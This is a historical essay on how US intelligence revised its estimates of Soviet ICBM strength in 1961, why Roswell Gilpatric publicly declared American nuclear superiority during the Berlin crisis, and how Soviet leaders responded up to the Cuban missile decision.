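The Army and Navy were nearly right, and they had good reasons. They repeated the Army's 1960 argument that the failure to find any bases was itself evidence. They also pointed out that the Soviets usually built a trial launch site at the test range before or while building sites in the field. The Soviets had probably not finished the trial site for the ICBM until late 1960 or early 1961. Since a field site took about 18 months to build, they could hardly have many in service by June.

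Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, wanted the estimate to include the largest force the Soviets could have, which he put at 200 launchers. He thought a force half that size was much more likely, but that policymakers needed to know what the evidence could not rule out. This was a fair point, since the range of 50 to 100 was so uncertain. But by the same reasoning, the estimate should also have included the smallest possible force, which was close to zero on the June evidence.

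The agencies also had a clue they could not yet interpret. Until mid-1960, about 80 per cent of Soviet ICBMs had flown successfully once they left the pad, but in the first four months of 1961 only six out of ten reached the target area. The agencies thought the Soviets might be trying out redesigned parts or training inexperienced crews, and mentioned only as a possibility that the Soviets had begun testing a new missile.

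### Recognising a missile base

By September the agencies were sure that the Soviets were testing new missiles. They had detected 39 launches from Tyuratam since January. Thirteen used the old rocket, and twelve of those succeeded. The other 26 used new designs, and only about half succeeded. The tests suggested that the bases were missing because the Soviets had built few launchers for the first ICBM while they waited for a better one.

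The test range also helped analysts recognise bases elsewhere. Tyuratam had three launch areas, which the Americans called A, B and C. Areas A and B each had a massive pad beside a deep pit, with railway lines running up to it. Area C, which the Soviets had begun in the second half of 1959, had two simpler pads without pits. Crews would prepare a missile in a nearby building and take it to the pad by road. In June the agencies had guessed that bases in the field would look roughly like Area C, but they had no example of such a base.

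The satellites supplied several that summer. At Yur'ya, photo interpreters saw eight launchers under construction, in four pairs a few miles apart, and the pads closely resembled the pair at Area C. They found similar pads at Yoshkar-Ola, in the same broad region, and at Verkhnyaya Salda in the Urals. Near Kostroma, closer to Moscow, they saw a new clearing that would fit a pair of pads. With Plesetsk, that made five confirmed or possible complexes. According to the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961), which has the text of the September estimate, analysts had not previously suspected Yoshkar-Ola or Kostroma. They could also now establish that many of the places they had suspected had no ICBM complex.

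The discovery of these bases was a reason to lower the estimate of current Soviet strength. The three confirmed complexes were still under construction, and their pads suited a smaller missile that was not yet ready. The Soviets could in theory have adapted the old rocket to fit the pads, but only by redesigning much of the equipment for moving, raising and fuelling it. The bases were therefore good evidence of a force the Soviets would have in a year or two.

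The method worked only for bases that resembled something at the test range and were visible from above. The Soviets had hidden the new complexes from people on the ground by building them in remote forests, but clearings with pads and new roads stood out in satellite photographs. Plesetsk was harder to interpret because the analysts had only partial pictures of it and could not see any launchers. They thought it had at least two launchers, possibly four or more, and housing for 5,000 to 15,000 people.

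### The September estimate

The agencies approved the new estimate, NIE 11-8/1-61, on 21 September. They said they had good coverage of more than half of the areas where the Soviets were most likely to put ICBMs. They put current strength at 10 to 25 launchers and did not expect it to rise much in the next few months. The low figure allowed for a few launchers at Tyuratam and one other complex, perhaps Plesetsk. The high figure allowed for a few more complexes that the satellites had missed.

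The Hyland panel, meeting again with mostly new members, had reached much the same conclusion earlier in the month. According to Parkinson and Potter, the panel thought the Soviets might have as many as 50 launch pads in use or under construction, but no more than 25 in operation. The panel said this was not enough for a first strike.

The agencies could now also base a forecast on construction sites. For the high figure, they assumed that the Soviets already had 25 launchers, were building eight complexes of eight launchers each, and would start four more complexes by the end of the year. That made 121 launchers by the middle of 1963, which they rounded to 125. For the low figure, they assumed ten existing launchers and a total of eight new complexes, which made 74, or roughly 75. The later count for mid-1963 was 91, which was within the forecast range, although the agencies had still overestimated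 the force of 1961.

### Proving a negative

Analysts could confirm a Soviet missile base from one good photograph, but to show that there were only a few, they had to search everywhere that others might be. Bird and Bird write that only full coverage of every potential launch site would have been proof. The agencies did not have that in September 1961, when they had good coverage of little more than half of the most likely areas. But, as with the U-2 photographs in 1960, an incomplete search could still show that a large force was very improbable.

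The following calculation is an illustration, not the analysts' method. In February 1960 the agencies had projected at least 140 launchers for mid-1961, or about 18 complexes if each had eight launchers, as at Yur'ya. If each complex had an even chance of being seen, independently of the others, the Americans would have found nine on average, and five or fewer only about 5 per cent of the time.

This understates the evidence against 140 operational launchers, because only one of the five complexes the Americans found, Plesetsk, could have been in operation. On the same assumptions, the chance of finding no more than one of 18 operational complexes is about one in 14,000. A smaller force is much harder to rule out. If the Soviets had 50 launchers in six complexes, the chance of finding no more than one complex would be about 11 per cent.

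The real odds were less extreme, mainly because the chances were not independent. Satellites photographed the country in bands, and cloud could hide a whole region, so the Americans were likely to see or miss neighbouring bases together. They could also photograph a base without recognising it, as Plesetsk showed. The Soviets might have chosen places that the Americans thought unlikely, or started work after the satellite had passed. But complexes for the old rocket may have been smaller than Yur'ya. In that case 140 launchers would have needed more than 18 complexes, and the Americans would have been even less likely to miss so many.

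The Air Force's intelligence chief rejected the new figure. He thought the Soviets had about 50 operational launchers and would have about 100 in mid-1962 and 250 in mid-1963. He also thought the existing force was a serious threat to American bombers and missiles, while the other agencies called that threat limited. But his estimate of 50 was less than half his June figure, so the photographs had evidently influenced him too.

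Some of his reasons, which appear in the fuller text that the CIA released, were reasonable. The first ICBM had performed well, had been ready for use for more than 18 months, and was still being fired. He found it hard to believe that the Soviets would leave such a gap in their defences while they waited for its successor. But the Soviets were also using the old rocket to launch spacecraft, and the other agencies had a better explanation for the lack of bases.

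He also argued that aggressive Soviet behaviour in 1961 was a sign of substantial strength. This was a poor argument, because Khrushchev would have behaved the same way if he was bluffing.

The agencies needed several more years of photography before they could say with confidence that there were no bases they had missed. Greer quotes a 1968 intelligence report in which analysts stated flatly that the Soviets had started no new ICBM complexes in the past year. They could do so because by then they trusted the satellites to find any that existed.

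### The missiles aimed at Europe

The same photographs confirmed that the Soviet Union had a large force of medium-range missiles. In September the agencies estimated that it had 250 to 300 operational launchers for them, at least ten times their estimate for ICBMs. Most were in the western Soviet Union, within range of NATO targets from Norway to Turkey. The agencies believed that about 50 others were in the south and the Far East, within range of targets including Suez, Pakistan and Japan.

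This was essentially the same number as in June, but the evidence was now much better. Analysts had firmly identified about 50 sites, with some 200 launch pads, in a wide belt from the Baltic to southern Ukraine. They recognised the sites by their likeness to launch areas at Kapustin Yar, just as they had matched the ICBM bases to Tyuratam. The agencies had thought that the missile units moved around the country, because their equipment travelled on trucks, but most or all of the units turned out to have fixed sites.

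The figure was still partly an inference. About three-quarters of the sites looked finished or nearly finished, but the photographs did not show whether the crews, missiles and equipment were in place, so the agencies relied on other evidence about production and training. They were confident enough to predict that the force, with a new 2,000-mile missile, would reach 350 to 450 launchers in 1962 or 1963.

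According to the State Department text, the agencies concluded that Soviet claims of greatly increased striking power rested mainly on a "massive capability" against Europe and other nearby targets. Against the United States, the Soviets still relied mostly on bombers and submarine-launched missiles. Their few ICBMs could destroy a number of American cities, but not enough of the American nuclear force to prevent retaliation. Khrushchev's threats therefore remained far more credible in London, Paris and Bonn than in Washington, even after the missile gap ended.

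## The decision to speak, and what Gilpatric said

In September 1961 President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union had far fewer ICBMs than his agencies had thought. Khrushchev was relying partly on Western fear of those missiles in the crisis then under way over Berlin. On 21 October Roswell Gilpatric, the second-ranking official at the Pentagon, told business executives in Virginia that the United States could do at least as much damage after a Soviet surprise attack as the Soviets could do by striking first. He did not say how many missiles the Soviets had or how the Americans knew.

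### The Berlin crisis of 1961

Khrushchev had let his first Berlin deadline pass in 1959. When he met Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961, he set another, threatening to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany by the end of the year. The treaty, he said, would end the right of American, British and French troops to be in West Berlin. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the Pentagon official Paul Nitze, Khrushchev also said that if the Americans wanted to start a war over Germany, "let it be so", but Soviet note-takers left the remark out of the transcript.

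The Western garrisons were too small to hold West Berlin against the Soviet army, so Kennedy could defend it only by threatening to use nuclear weapons. He could make that threat more convincingly if both sides believed the United States was ahead.

In late July Kennedy announced another $3.2 billion of defence spending. On 13 August the East Germans put up the barbed wire that became the Berlin Wall. It stopped their citizens from fleeing to the West, but it did not settle whether Western troops could stay in Berlin. The Soviet government suspended the troop cuts that Khrushchev had justified with his missile claims, raised its defence budget and resumed nuclear testing.

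General Charles Cabell, the acting director of the CIA, sent the White House an urgent memorandum without waiting for the other agencies to review it. He reported in *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor, September 6* that the current estimate of 50 to 100 Soviet ICBM launchers was "probably too high". He concluded that the Soviets were conducting their foreign policy "from a position of less strength" than they had tried to suggest. The agencies formally cut the estimate two weeks later.

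Berlin was still not safe. Khrushchev had said that if the West tried to keep its access to the city by force, he would respond with force, and Cabell wrote, "We believe him." Cabell expected the Soviets to try to keep any fighting limited and non-nuclear. He also warned that they might explode a much larger bomb than before to strengthen their military image.

On 10 October Kennedy and his advisers discussed a plan for responding step by step if the Soviets blocked access to Berlin. Nitze argued that, before using any nuclear weapons, the United States should seriously consider a first strike on Soviet strategic forces. He said that with such a strike "we could in some real sense be victorious", but that the country might lose if the Soviets struck first. His superior, Robert McNamara, disagreed in front of the president.

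A week later Khrushchev told a Communist Party congress in Moscow that he no longer insisted on a treaty by the end of the year, and that the Soviet Union would soon test a 50-megaton bomb. Gilpatric spoke four days after Khrushchev, so his speech cannot have caused Khrushchev to drop the deadline. The danger continued, and American and Soviet tanks confronted each other at a Berlin crossing on 27 October.

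### Silence, a private warning, a leak or a speech

Kennedy could have said nothing about the new estimate. Weapons and Warfare gives two arguments for silence. Disclosing the estimate might make Khrushchev feel threatened and rush to build more missiles, and it would show him how good American intelligence had become. Kennedy also had a political reason to keep quiet, because he had campaigned on the missile gap. But if he kept quiet, Khrushchev could go on threatening the West over Berlin with missiles he did not have.

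A private warning would have let Khrushchev change course without public humiliation. The president and his brother Robert, the attorney general, had a secret channel to him. At the JFK Library forum in 2011, the historian Timothy Naftali found it odd that nobody in the administration's recorded discussions had suggested using it to tell Khrushchev that the Americans knew he was bluffing.

American officials did warn the Soviets privately about American strength. On 15 July Nitze had lunch with the Soviet ambassador, Mikhail Menshikov, and said it was not difficult to calculate what 1,000, 7,000 or 20,000 megatons would do to Russia. At the Soviet embassy on 9 October he heard that the Soviets could destroy Germany within ten minutes, and answered that the United States could destroy Moscow or Leningrad just as quickly. In his biography's account of these conversations, Nitze did not mention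 how few missiles the Soviets had.

A private message would not have reassured the NATO allies, who were also hearing Khrushchev's threats. Khrushchev could have kept bluffing in public, knowing that the Americans had chosen not to contradict him openly.

The news leaked anyway. According to Weapons and Warfare, Joseph Alsop reported at the end of September that the agencies had drastically reduced their figures. He was the columnist who had done most to promote the idea of a missile gap, so he had no obvious reason to invent its disappearance. It is unclear whether anyone authorised the leak. A newspaper column suited the administration because it committed nobody, but that also meant Moscow and the allies could not treat it as American policy.

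Only an official speech would put the government's authority behind the claim and reach all these audiences at once. It also carried the greatest risks. The historian Michael Beschloss later wrote that Gilpatric's speech broke Kennedy's own rule against backing an enemy into a dangerous corner.

### A campaign that began before the estimate

The idea of claiming superiority in public predated the September estimate. Edward Murrow's memorandum on foreign opinion is undated in the State Department's documentary volume, but in it Murrow advised on a forthcoming presidential report to Congress, presumably Kennedy's defence message of 28 March 1961. He therefore wrote it in the first weeks of the administration, when the agencies still expected a large Soviet missile force.

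Murrow wanted the government to avoid any suggestion that America was weaker overall, "no matter what substantive facts the review may reveal". If the facts allowed, he wanted officials to stress American warheads, bombers and Polaris submarines, and to treat the missile gap as having limited significance because it concerned only one way of delivering weapons. Gilpatric made much the same case in October. He had better evidence by then, but Murrow's advice shows why an outsider might have hesitated to believe him, since an administration that was behind would have had the same reason to say it was ahead.

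In his interview for WGBH, Gilpatric also described a gradual campaign of statements by McNamara, Nitze and himself, "culminating" in his October speech. He said they wanted to reassure allies and, particularly after the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in April, to show Khrushchev that they did not feel weak.

Critics gave the administration another reason to speak. In May the West German defence minister, Franz Josef Strauss, had complained that theorists were weakening the credibility of the nuclear deterrent. In late September Senator Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican, said that Khrushchev knew of America's nuclear advantage but was confident that Kennedy would not use it, because the administration kept emphasising conventional forces. In *JFK's Missile Gap*, a United Press International analysis from that December, Cordry (1961) noted that officials became more assertive soon after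 her speech. The timing suggests that such criticism had some effect, but officials already had several other reasons to speak.

Kennedy was still cautious. On 11 October a reporter asked him whether the United States had done enough to convince Soviet leaders that it would meet force with force. He listed what he had added to American defences, including a 14 per cent budget increase, but did not compare them with Soviet forces. Six days later Khrushchev told the party congress that the president had recently called the two sides' forces equal, and that, if so, threatening war would be unwise. Khrushchev could still present the balance as even because no senior American had publicly given the new assessment.

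### Why a deputy secretary spoke to businessmen

Gilpatric spoke to the Business Council, a group of leading corporate executives, at Hot Springs, Virginia. Reeves says the real audience was Khrushchev and other world leaders, not the businessmen. An ordinary speaking engagement let Gilpatric talk about American strength without calling a special press conference in the middle of a crisis.

The choice of speaker had a similar advantage, because a deputy secretary of defence could speak with authority about American forces but was easier for Khrushchev to ignore than the president was.

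Daniel Ellsberg, a RAND analyst then working at the Pentagon, had proposed a similar speech for Kennedy and drafted language for him to call Khrushchev's bluff. According to *Daniel Ellsberg* (Hawkins, 2023), the White House aide Carl Kaysen objected that it did not suit Kennedy's "more conciliatory style", and Kennedy did not use it.

The confusion over the missile gap in February had also made Kennedy and McNamara awkward messengers at home. If either had announced that America was far ahead, reporters would have asked what had changed.

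The administration still made sure people knew that Gilpatric was speaking on its behalf. According to a digest of the day's news by Realtime1960s, officials had cleared his remarks "at the highest level", and Time reported that both the State Department and Kennedy had approved them.

### Who wrote the speech

Gilpatric described how the speech was drafted in a March 1986 interview, the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Roswell Gilpatric, 1986*. Bundy, the national security adviser, prepared parts of the speech, as did "people like Adam Yarmolinsky", one of McNamara's assistants. McNamara and Gilpatric revised the text together, and Gilpatric took it to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, who made some changes. Kennedy read it in advance.

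Reeves says Kennedy edited the speech "line by line and number by number". That may be true, but Gilpatric, who was directly involved, said only that Kennedy had read it.

Ellsberg later said that he had written some of it too. In *The Doomsday Machine*, which Hawkins quotes, he refers to "my draft passages for the Gilpatric speech". He meant them to warn the Soviets that using armoured divisions to block American patrols on the roads to Berlin would risk American first use of nuclear weapons. Gilpatric did not mention him in the interview. The two accounts are compatible, because a junior analyst's paragraphs could have reached Gilpatric through Yarmolinsky or another assistant. But Hawkins goes too far in treating the whole speech as Ellsberg's.

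Ellsberg's account also differs from the official one. He told The Real News Network that he learned in September, from people who broke security rules to tell him, that the Soviets had four ICBMs. The September estimate put the number at 10 to 25, and John Prados said at the Kennedy Library forum that no national estimate ever gave the figure of four. Ellsberg may have heard a count for Plesetsk alone. If so, his informants were right about the whole force, although the agencies could not yet rule out other bases.

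### What Gilpatric said

Gilpatric began with Berlin. He said that the government had called up about 150,000 reservists and reinforced the garrison, but that these were "quick-fix measures". America's real strength, he said, was "much more broadly based". He then described its nuclear forces, starting with 600 heavy bombers. Weapons and Warfare adds that he mentioned six Polaris submarines and dozens of ICBMs.

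The speech contained no corresponding list for the Soviet Union. The table below adds one, using Cabell's memorandum, the September estimate and Garthoff's figure for heavy bombers.

| Weapon | United States, according to Gilpatric | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers | 600 | 150 at most, plus 50 tankers |
| Medium bombers | "Many more" | About 975 |
| ICBMs | Dozens | 10–25 launchers estimated, 4 by later count |
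| Missile submarines | 6 | 21 in the Northern Fleet |

The last three rows need some care. The Soviet Union had plenty of medium bombers, but they could reach the United States only on one-way flights, while American crews could refuel in the air. Polaris submarines carried 16 missiles each, whereas Soviet submarines carried only a few, with a much shorter range. Two dozen American ICBMs would have roughly matched the high estimate of the Soviet force. On the evidence Gilpatric had, America's lead was much clearer in bombers and submarines than in ICBMs, the weapons the missile gap was about.

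Gilpatric also said that the United States had "tens of thousands" of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons, with more than one warhead for each. This figure included tactical weapons, many of which could not have reached the Soviet Union from America. The American Prospect (1994) puts the number of deliverable nuclear bombs at more than 3,400.

Gilpatric's central claim was that the force America could use after a surprise attack would be "as great as—perhaps greater than—the total undamaged force" the Soviets could launch in a first strike. He then restated this, saying that the American second strike was "at least as extensive as what the Soviets can deliver by striking first".

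This let Gilpatric claim a large lead without giving any Soviet numbers, because anyone could work out the implied balance. If half the American force would survive a surprise attack, the full force had to be at least twice as powerful as the Soviet force for the survivors to match it, or at least four times as powerful if only a quarter would survive.

Gilpatric's claim also addressed the fear behind the missile gap, which was that a Soviet first strike might disarm the United States. The September estimate supported him, because so few missiles could not have destroyed the bombers on the ground. In the earlier hypothetical case of fifty bomber bases, 25 missiles, each with an even chance of destroying one base, would leave 37 or 38 intact on average. The claim would hold even if the Soviets had somewhat more missiles than the agencies thought, because the United States had a great many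 bombers, as well as submarines at sea that ICBMs could not easily hit.

Gilpatric was more confident in public than in private about whether American ICBMs would survive an attack. In *Letter from Gilpatric to President Kennedy, October 9*, Gilpatric (1961) had written that the vulnerability of American ICBM sites was among the subjects on which the Pentagon most lacked data about the effects of nuclear weapons. He was asking for permission to prepare nuclear tests, so he had a reason to stress what he did not know. His public statement that a sneak attack "could not effectively disarm us" was still reasonable, since the United States did not rely mainly on ICBMs.

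The comparison was also threatening, because if the United States could match the Soviet Union after being attacked, it could do far more damage by attacking first. Gilpatric spoke only of retaliation against a surprise attack, but Soviet leaders, whose few ICBMs stood on open pads, could draw this conclusion themselves. He also refused to rule out tactical nuclear weapons in a limited war. He said that if interference with American rights led to violence, "as it well might", the United States "does not intend to be defeated".

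### How many ICBMs the United States had

Published figures for the American force that October conflict badly. The American Prospect reports 185 ICBMs, which is hard to reconcile with Gilpatric's "dozens" and with other sources on the pace of deployment.

In February 1961 Time counted only ten Atlas missiles, of which no more than five were ever operational at once. To reach 185 by October, the Air Force would have had to add about 22 missiles a month, before the mass-produced Minuteman was ready. The 1957 plans had called for only 65 by 1961. The American Prospect is also wrong about the Soviet side, since it says a 1961 national estimate showed four ICBMs.

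The true number of American ICBMs was therefore probably a few dozen. Even if the figure of 185 included the 96 missiles on the six Polaris submarines, it would still leave 89 ICBMs, which seems high. Reeves's figure of 108 American missiles able to reach Soviet targets in 1960 must also include shorter-range missiles in Europe or at sea.

### Protecting the sources

Gilpatric referred only vaguely to intelligence. He said the Iron Curtain was "not so impenetrable" that Americans had to accept the Kremlin's boasts at face value. In the long text that Time printed, he gives no Soviet missile count and names no source. Hawkins writes that the Americans, in calling the bluff, told Moscow it had four ICBMs at Plesetsk, but Gilpatric gave neither the number nor the location.

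Gilpatric's vagueness protected American sources. If he had named the new bases at Yur'ya and Yoshkar-Ola, Soviet officers could have worked out that American satellites had photographed them. If he had repeated what Soviet missile officers said in private about their government's exaggerations, Soviet security men would have looked for an informer while Oleg Penkovsky was still spying in Moscow. A general statement that the Americans knew the boasts were exaggerated could have been based on satellites, old U-2 photographs, radars, a spy or a combination of these.

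The administration was keeping the satellite evidence from most of its own officials too. Thomas Powers explains in The New York Review of Books that people needed clearances above Top Secret, code-named Talent and Keyhole, to see what aircraft and satellites had photographed. By Ellsberg's account, only a handful of people at RAND had them, and he could not tell his colleagues what he had learned, even though it invalidated much of their work. In August an officer at SAC headquarters had told him that SAC's commander, General Thomas Power, believed the Soviets had 1,000 ICBMs.

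### Why Moscow could believe it

Gilpatric's words proved little by themselves, since a government can claim to be ahead whether or not it is. But Soviet leaders could check the most important part of what he said without seeing any photographs. They knew they had only four ICBM launchers, and they could compare their whole nuclear force with his description of the American one.

The Soviets could also check much of what Gilpatric said about American forces. Congress debated military budgets in public, newspapers reported on new missiles and submarines, and the bombers were based at known airfields. Soviet intelligence might have doubted the exact totals, but not that the United States had a much larger bomber force.

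The Soviets could not tell from the speech how much the Americans knew. Gilpatric might have been guessing that Khrushchev was bluffing, as Eisenhower had largely done. Two facts made a guess less likely, though neither was proof. Gilpatric was contradicting Kennedy's campaign claim of a missile gap, which invited Republican attacks, and he was speaking less than a month after Alsop had reported the lower estimates of Soviet missiles.

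The allies had no inside knowledge of the Soviet force, so the administration briefed them in private and, according to Weapons and Warfare, showed them pictures. It also expected Soviet intelligence to hear of these briefings. Moscow would then learn that the Americans had photographs from its own agents, whom it had more reason to trust than an American speech. The briefings revealed more about the sources than Gilpatric had, but only to people the administration chose, and without an embarrassing public display.

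### What the allies needed to hear

Gilpatric said in 1986 that the speech was meant to convince the Soviet Union that the United States was ready to meet any threat around Berlin, and to persuade the NATO allies to accept "flexible response". Under this strategy, the allies would build up their conventional forces so that they would not have to choose between nuclear war and retreat.

These purposes explain why Gilpatric talked about nuclear superiority and then argued for more conventional forces. European governments suspected that the Americans wanted more soldiers in Europe because they were no longer willing to use nuclear weapons to defend it. He had to persuade them that stronger conventional forces would add to the nuclear deterrent and not replace it.

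He told them to judge Soviet rocket threats, "aimed particularly at the European members of the NATO alliance", against "the hard facts of United States nuclear superiority". But the Soviet medium-range missiles were real, and Gilpatric did not mention them. American superiority could not stop those missiles from destroying European cities. It could protect the allies only if Khrushchev believed Kennedy would risk nuclear war for them.

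Gilpatric left for Europe the next day. The Press' *U.S. Has Huge Bomb Stocks* (1961), a Reuters report in a New Zealand newspaper, lists his destinations as Bonn, Paris and London. It also gives a cruder version of his message, that America had tens of thousands of nuclear bombs that would bring victory in a major war. Gilpatric recalled meeting Strauss and the defence ministers of Britain and Italy. He said that being able to use the figures publicly had made his negotiations easier, but gave no example of a minister who changed his mind.

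### Repeating the message

Other members of the administration soon said the same thing. On 8 November Kennedy said that, in total military strength, the United States "would not trade places with any nation on ...". McNamara told a magazine that America had several times the nuclear power of the Soviet Union. In December Nitze claimed "a definite nuclear superiority" in a speech to the Institute for Strategic Studies in London. After these statements, Moscow could not dismiss Gilpatric's speech as the opinion of one deputy secretary.

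Kennedy also had to explain why he had said the opposite as a candidate. He told reporters in November that he had relied on public statements by people in a position to know, and cited Eisenhower's admission that the country was "somewhat behind" in long-range missiles. Cordry was not persuaded. He called Gilpatric's speech a "sharp turning point", but argued that nothing Kennedy had done since January could account for the change from dangerous weakness to clear superiority. He wrote that Gilpatric and McNamara were using the same Defense Department material as their predecessors, apart from the public count of nuclear weapons.

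The administration kept building missiles despite its lead. Gilpatric had told the Business Council that it was speeding up deliveries of Polaris submarines and expanding its capacity to produce Minuteman missiles. Kaysen asked whether the planned missile force was now too large, since officials had based it partly on exaggerated estimates of Soviet strength. In November officials set a goal of 1,200 ICBMs, half of what the Air Force wanted but about 50 per cent more than Kennedy and McNamara thought justified. Soviet leaders therefore learned that they were behind and that the Americans planned to extend their lead.

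## What the Soviet leaders did next, October 1961 to 1964

The Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, answered Gilpatric within two days, and a week after that the Soviet Union exploded the most powerful bomb ever tested. But Khrushchev had ordered the bomb in July, and he had dropped his Berlin deadline four days before Gilpatric spoke. In 1962 he secretly sent medium-range missiles to Cuba, and historians disagree about whether the exposure of his bluff contributed to that decision.

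### The order of events

| Date in 1961 | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 July | Khrushchev orders a 100-megaton bomb |
| Late August | The Soviet government announces new nuclear tests |
| 17 October | Khrushchev drops the Berlin deadline and announces a 50-megaton test |
| 21 October | Gilpatric speaks in Virginia |
| 23 October | Malinovsky replies at the party congress in Moscow |
| 30 October | The Soviets explode the 50-megaton bomb |

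Khrushchev gave up the deadline on a condition. In the official English text of his report, on the Marxists Internet Archive, he says that the date will matter less if the Western powers show "readiness to settle the German problem". He thought they might, because his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, had just held talks with Kennedy and other Western leaders. The CIA's *Current Intelligence Weekly Summary* (1961), written the day before Gilpatric's speech, listed the change among the highlights of Khrushchev's generally moderate report. The same day, The Spectator's *The Other Conference* (1961) credited the firm line Western governments had taken in recent months.

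Khrushchev may already have suspected that his bluff was failing, since Alsop had reported the lower American estimates about three weeks earlier. But he had other reasons to retreat. Kennedy had been strengthening his forces since July, the Wall had stopped East Germans from fleeing, and the talks offered a way to give up the deadline without seeming to surrender.

According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, Khrushchev had told the physicist Andrei Sakharov on 10 July 1961 to have a 100-megaton bomb ready for that autumn's test series, so that the series would have the greatest possible political effect. Time reported that the Soviet government, when it announced the tests, said its scientists were designing bombs of this size to fit rockets like those that had put the cosmonauts Gagarin and Titov into orbit.

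On 17 October Khrushchev departed from his prepared text to tell the congress that the series would probably end with a 50-megaton explosion. He said he also had a 100-megaton bomb but would not test it, because "we are likely to break our own windows". The White House (1961) replied that day that the United States had known how to make such bombs since 1957 and did not need them. It said the explosion could serve only "some unconfessed political purpose".

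Sakharov's team had designed one bomb for 100 megatons, and the Soviets tested it at half strength. Even at that strength, it was more than 3,300 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021). It exploded about four kilometres above Novaya Zemlya, in the Arctic, and its cloud rose to 67 kilometres, according to the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *USSR 'Tsar Bomba' Test*.

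### Malinovsky's reply

News of Gilpatric's speech reached Moscow during the congress, where Khrushchev had already argued publicly with the Chinese delegates. According to Weapons and Warfare, the organisers then moved Malinovsky's speech forward to 23 October. If so, Soviet leaders thought Gilpatric needed a quick answer, although he was only a deputy secretary.

Malinovsky dismissed "this petty speech" and said, to stormy applause, "The threat does not frighten us!" He claimed that American warheads yielded only 5 megatons, while Soviet warheads yielded from 20 or 30 up to 100 megatons and could reach any target. In the passages that Weapons and Warfare quotes, he disputed the size of the warheads but not Gilpatric's comparison of the two forces. *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (Kahan and Long, 1972) reports that he also accused the United States of "preparing a surprise nuclear attack". The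 accusation was propaganda, but Gilpatric's comparison had given Soviet officers some reason to fear such an attack.

The boast about warheads was another exaggeration. The 50-megaton bomb weighed 60,000 pounds, and no Soviet rocket could carry it. In the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8–63* (1963), the American agencies expected most Soviet ICBMs to carry warheads of 3 to 6 megatons until at least the middle of 1965. Those warheads were about the same size as the American ones that Malinovsky had mocked.

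Malinovsky also claimed success with "the problem of destroying rockets in flight". Khrushchev had been more careful in September, when the journalist C. L. Sulzberger asked him whether the Soviet Union had an anti-missile missile. According to the CIA's *Soviet Public Statements Bearing on Anti-Missile Defense* (1961), he said only that he was satisfied with the work.

In a less noticeable but militarily more important passage of his speech, Malinovsky said that the armed forces must be ready to forestall a surprise attack with a "timely and devastating blow". The CIA analyst Halpern (1962), in *Soviet Strategic Doctrine for the Start of War*, identified this as the first public statement of a doctrine of pre-emption, which meant striking first if an enemy attack seemed imminent. The doctrine seems to predate Gilpatric's speech, although Malinovsky's statement could easily pass for a response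 to it. Halpern had top-secret Soviet military articles, and he found hints of the doctrine in 1960 and something close to an acknowledgement of it by July 1961.

Soviet generals therefore already knew they were vulnerable before Gilpatric spoke. In Halpern's reading, they saw that the American nuclear force was growing rapidly, felt that the secrecy around their own was "gradually receding", and doubted that they could retaliate effectively after an American attack. None of the secret material he used dated from after the autumn of 1961.

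### Bigger bombs in place of more missiles

Khrushchev had already begun to change his claims before Gilpatric's speech. Kahan and Long say that after the U-2 incident of May 1960 he boasted less about missiles and began to speak of "sufficiency" rather than "superiority". But on 17 October 1961 he still called the socialist side's forces "superior", though he offered equality as a fallback position.

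In the same speech he said that new Soviet rockets had flown more than 12,000 kilometres with great accuracy. He joked that American ships near the target area had measured the results, giving his engineers "something of a double check". This was a much better argument than his old ones about production, because the Americans could observe the flights. But observing them did not show how many rockets he had, and he gave no figure.

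After Gilpatric's speech, Khrushchev relied even more on the size of his bombs. In December he told a trade-union congress in Moscow that the Soviet Union had perfected 50- and 100-megaton bombs, and even larger ones. According to Time, he said the rockets that had launched his cosmonauts could easily be adapted to carry them.

Many American officers took the huge bomb as a sign of weakness, suggesting in Time's *The Atom* that the Soviets might not have enough missiles to deliver many smaller warheads. The physics supports them, because the area that a nuclear blast flattens grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the bomb's yield. A 50-megaton bomb flattens about 4.6 times as much area as a 5-megaton one, while ten separate 5-megaton bombs could flatten ten times as much and attack ten different places. A country with plenty of missiles would have little reason to prefer the single large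 bomb. But testing one gave Khrushchev something that seismographs around the world could confirm, unlike a claim about factories.

Soviet officers kept making claims about missile numbers. In November 1963 General Vladimir Tolubko, a senior commander of the missile forces, rejected McNamara's statement that the United States was ahead. *Russia Rejects U.S. Arms Lead*, in Papers Past, reports his claim that the Soviet Union could retaliate with several times as many missiles as the Western allies could fire at it. The Soviets were far behind in ICBMs, but he may have been counting the missiles aimed at Europe, for which American agencies had identified about 675 launch positions.

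### The case that exposure led to Cuba

In the spring of 1962 Khrushchev decided to base nuclear missiles in Cuba, where Fidel Castro had taken power three years earlier. An American U-2 photographed the sites in October, while the Soviets were still building them. Kennedy announced a naval blockade on 22 October and demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles. Six days later Khrushchev agreed, in return for a promise that the United States would not invade Cuba. Kennedy also secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

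Kahan and Long think that Khrushchev mainly wanted to improve the missile balance quickly. They cite Horelick and Rush and Roger Hilsman, the State Department's former intelligence chief, among the many analysts who agreed. In their account, Soviet leaders realised in late 1961 that the Americans could count and locate their few ICBMs. Threats based on missiles they did not have had lost their value, and American officials kept announcing that they were ahead. Khrushchev had spent years persuading the world to treat long-range missiles as the measure of a great power, so he now needed more of them.

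Medium-range missiles in Cuba could cheaply increase Soviet missile strength against the United States. The Soviet Union had hundreds of them and knew they worked. A crash programme of ICBMs would have been very expensive, and the existing models were slow to launch and easy to destroy. The CIA's *The Soviet Missile Base Venture in Cuba*, an internal study completed after the crisis, calculated that just 40 launchers on the island would increase that strength by more than 60 per cent.

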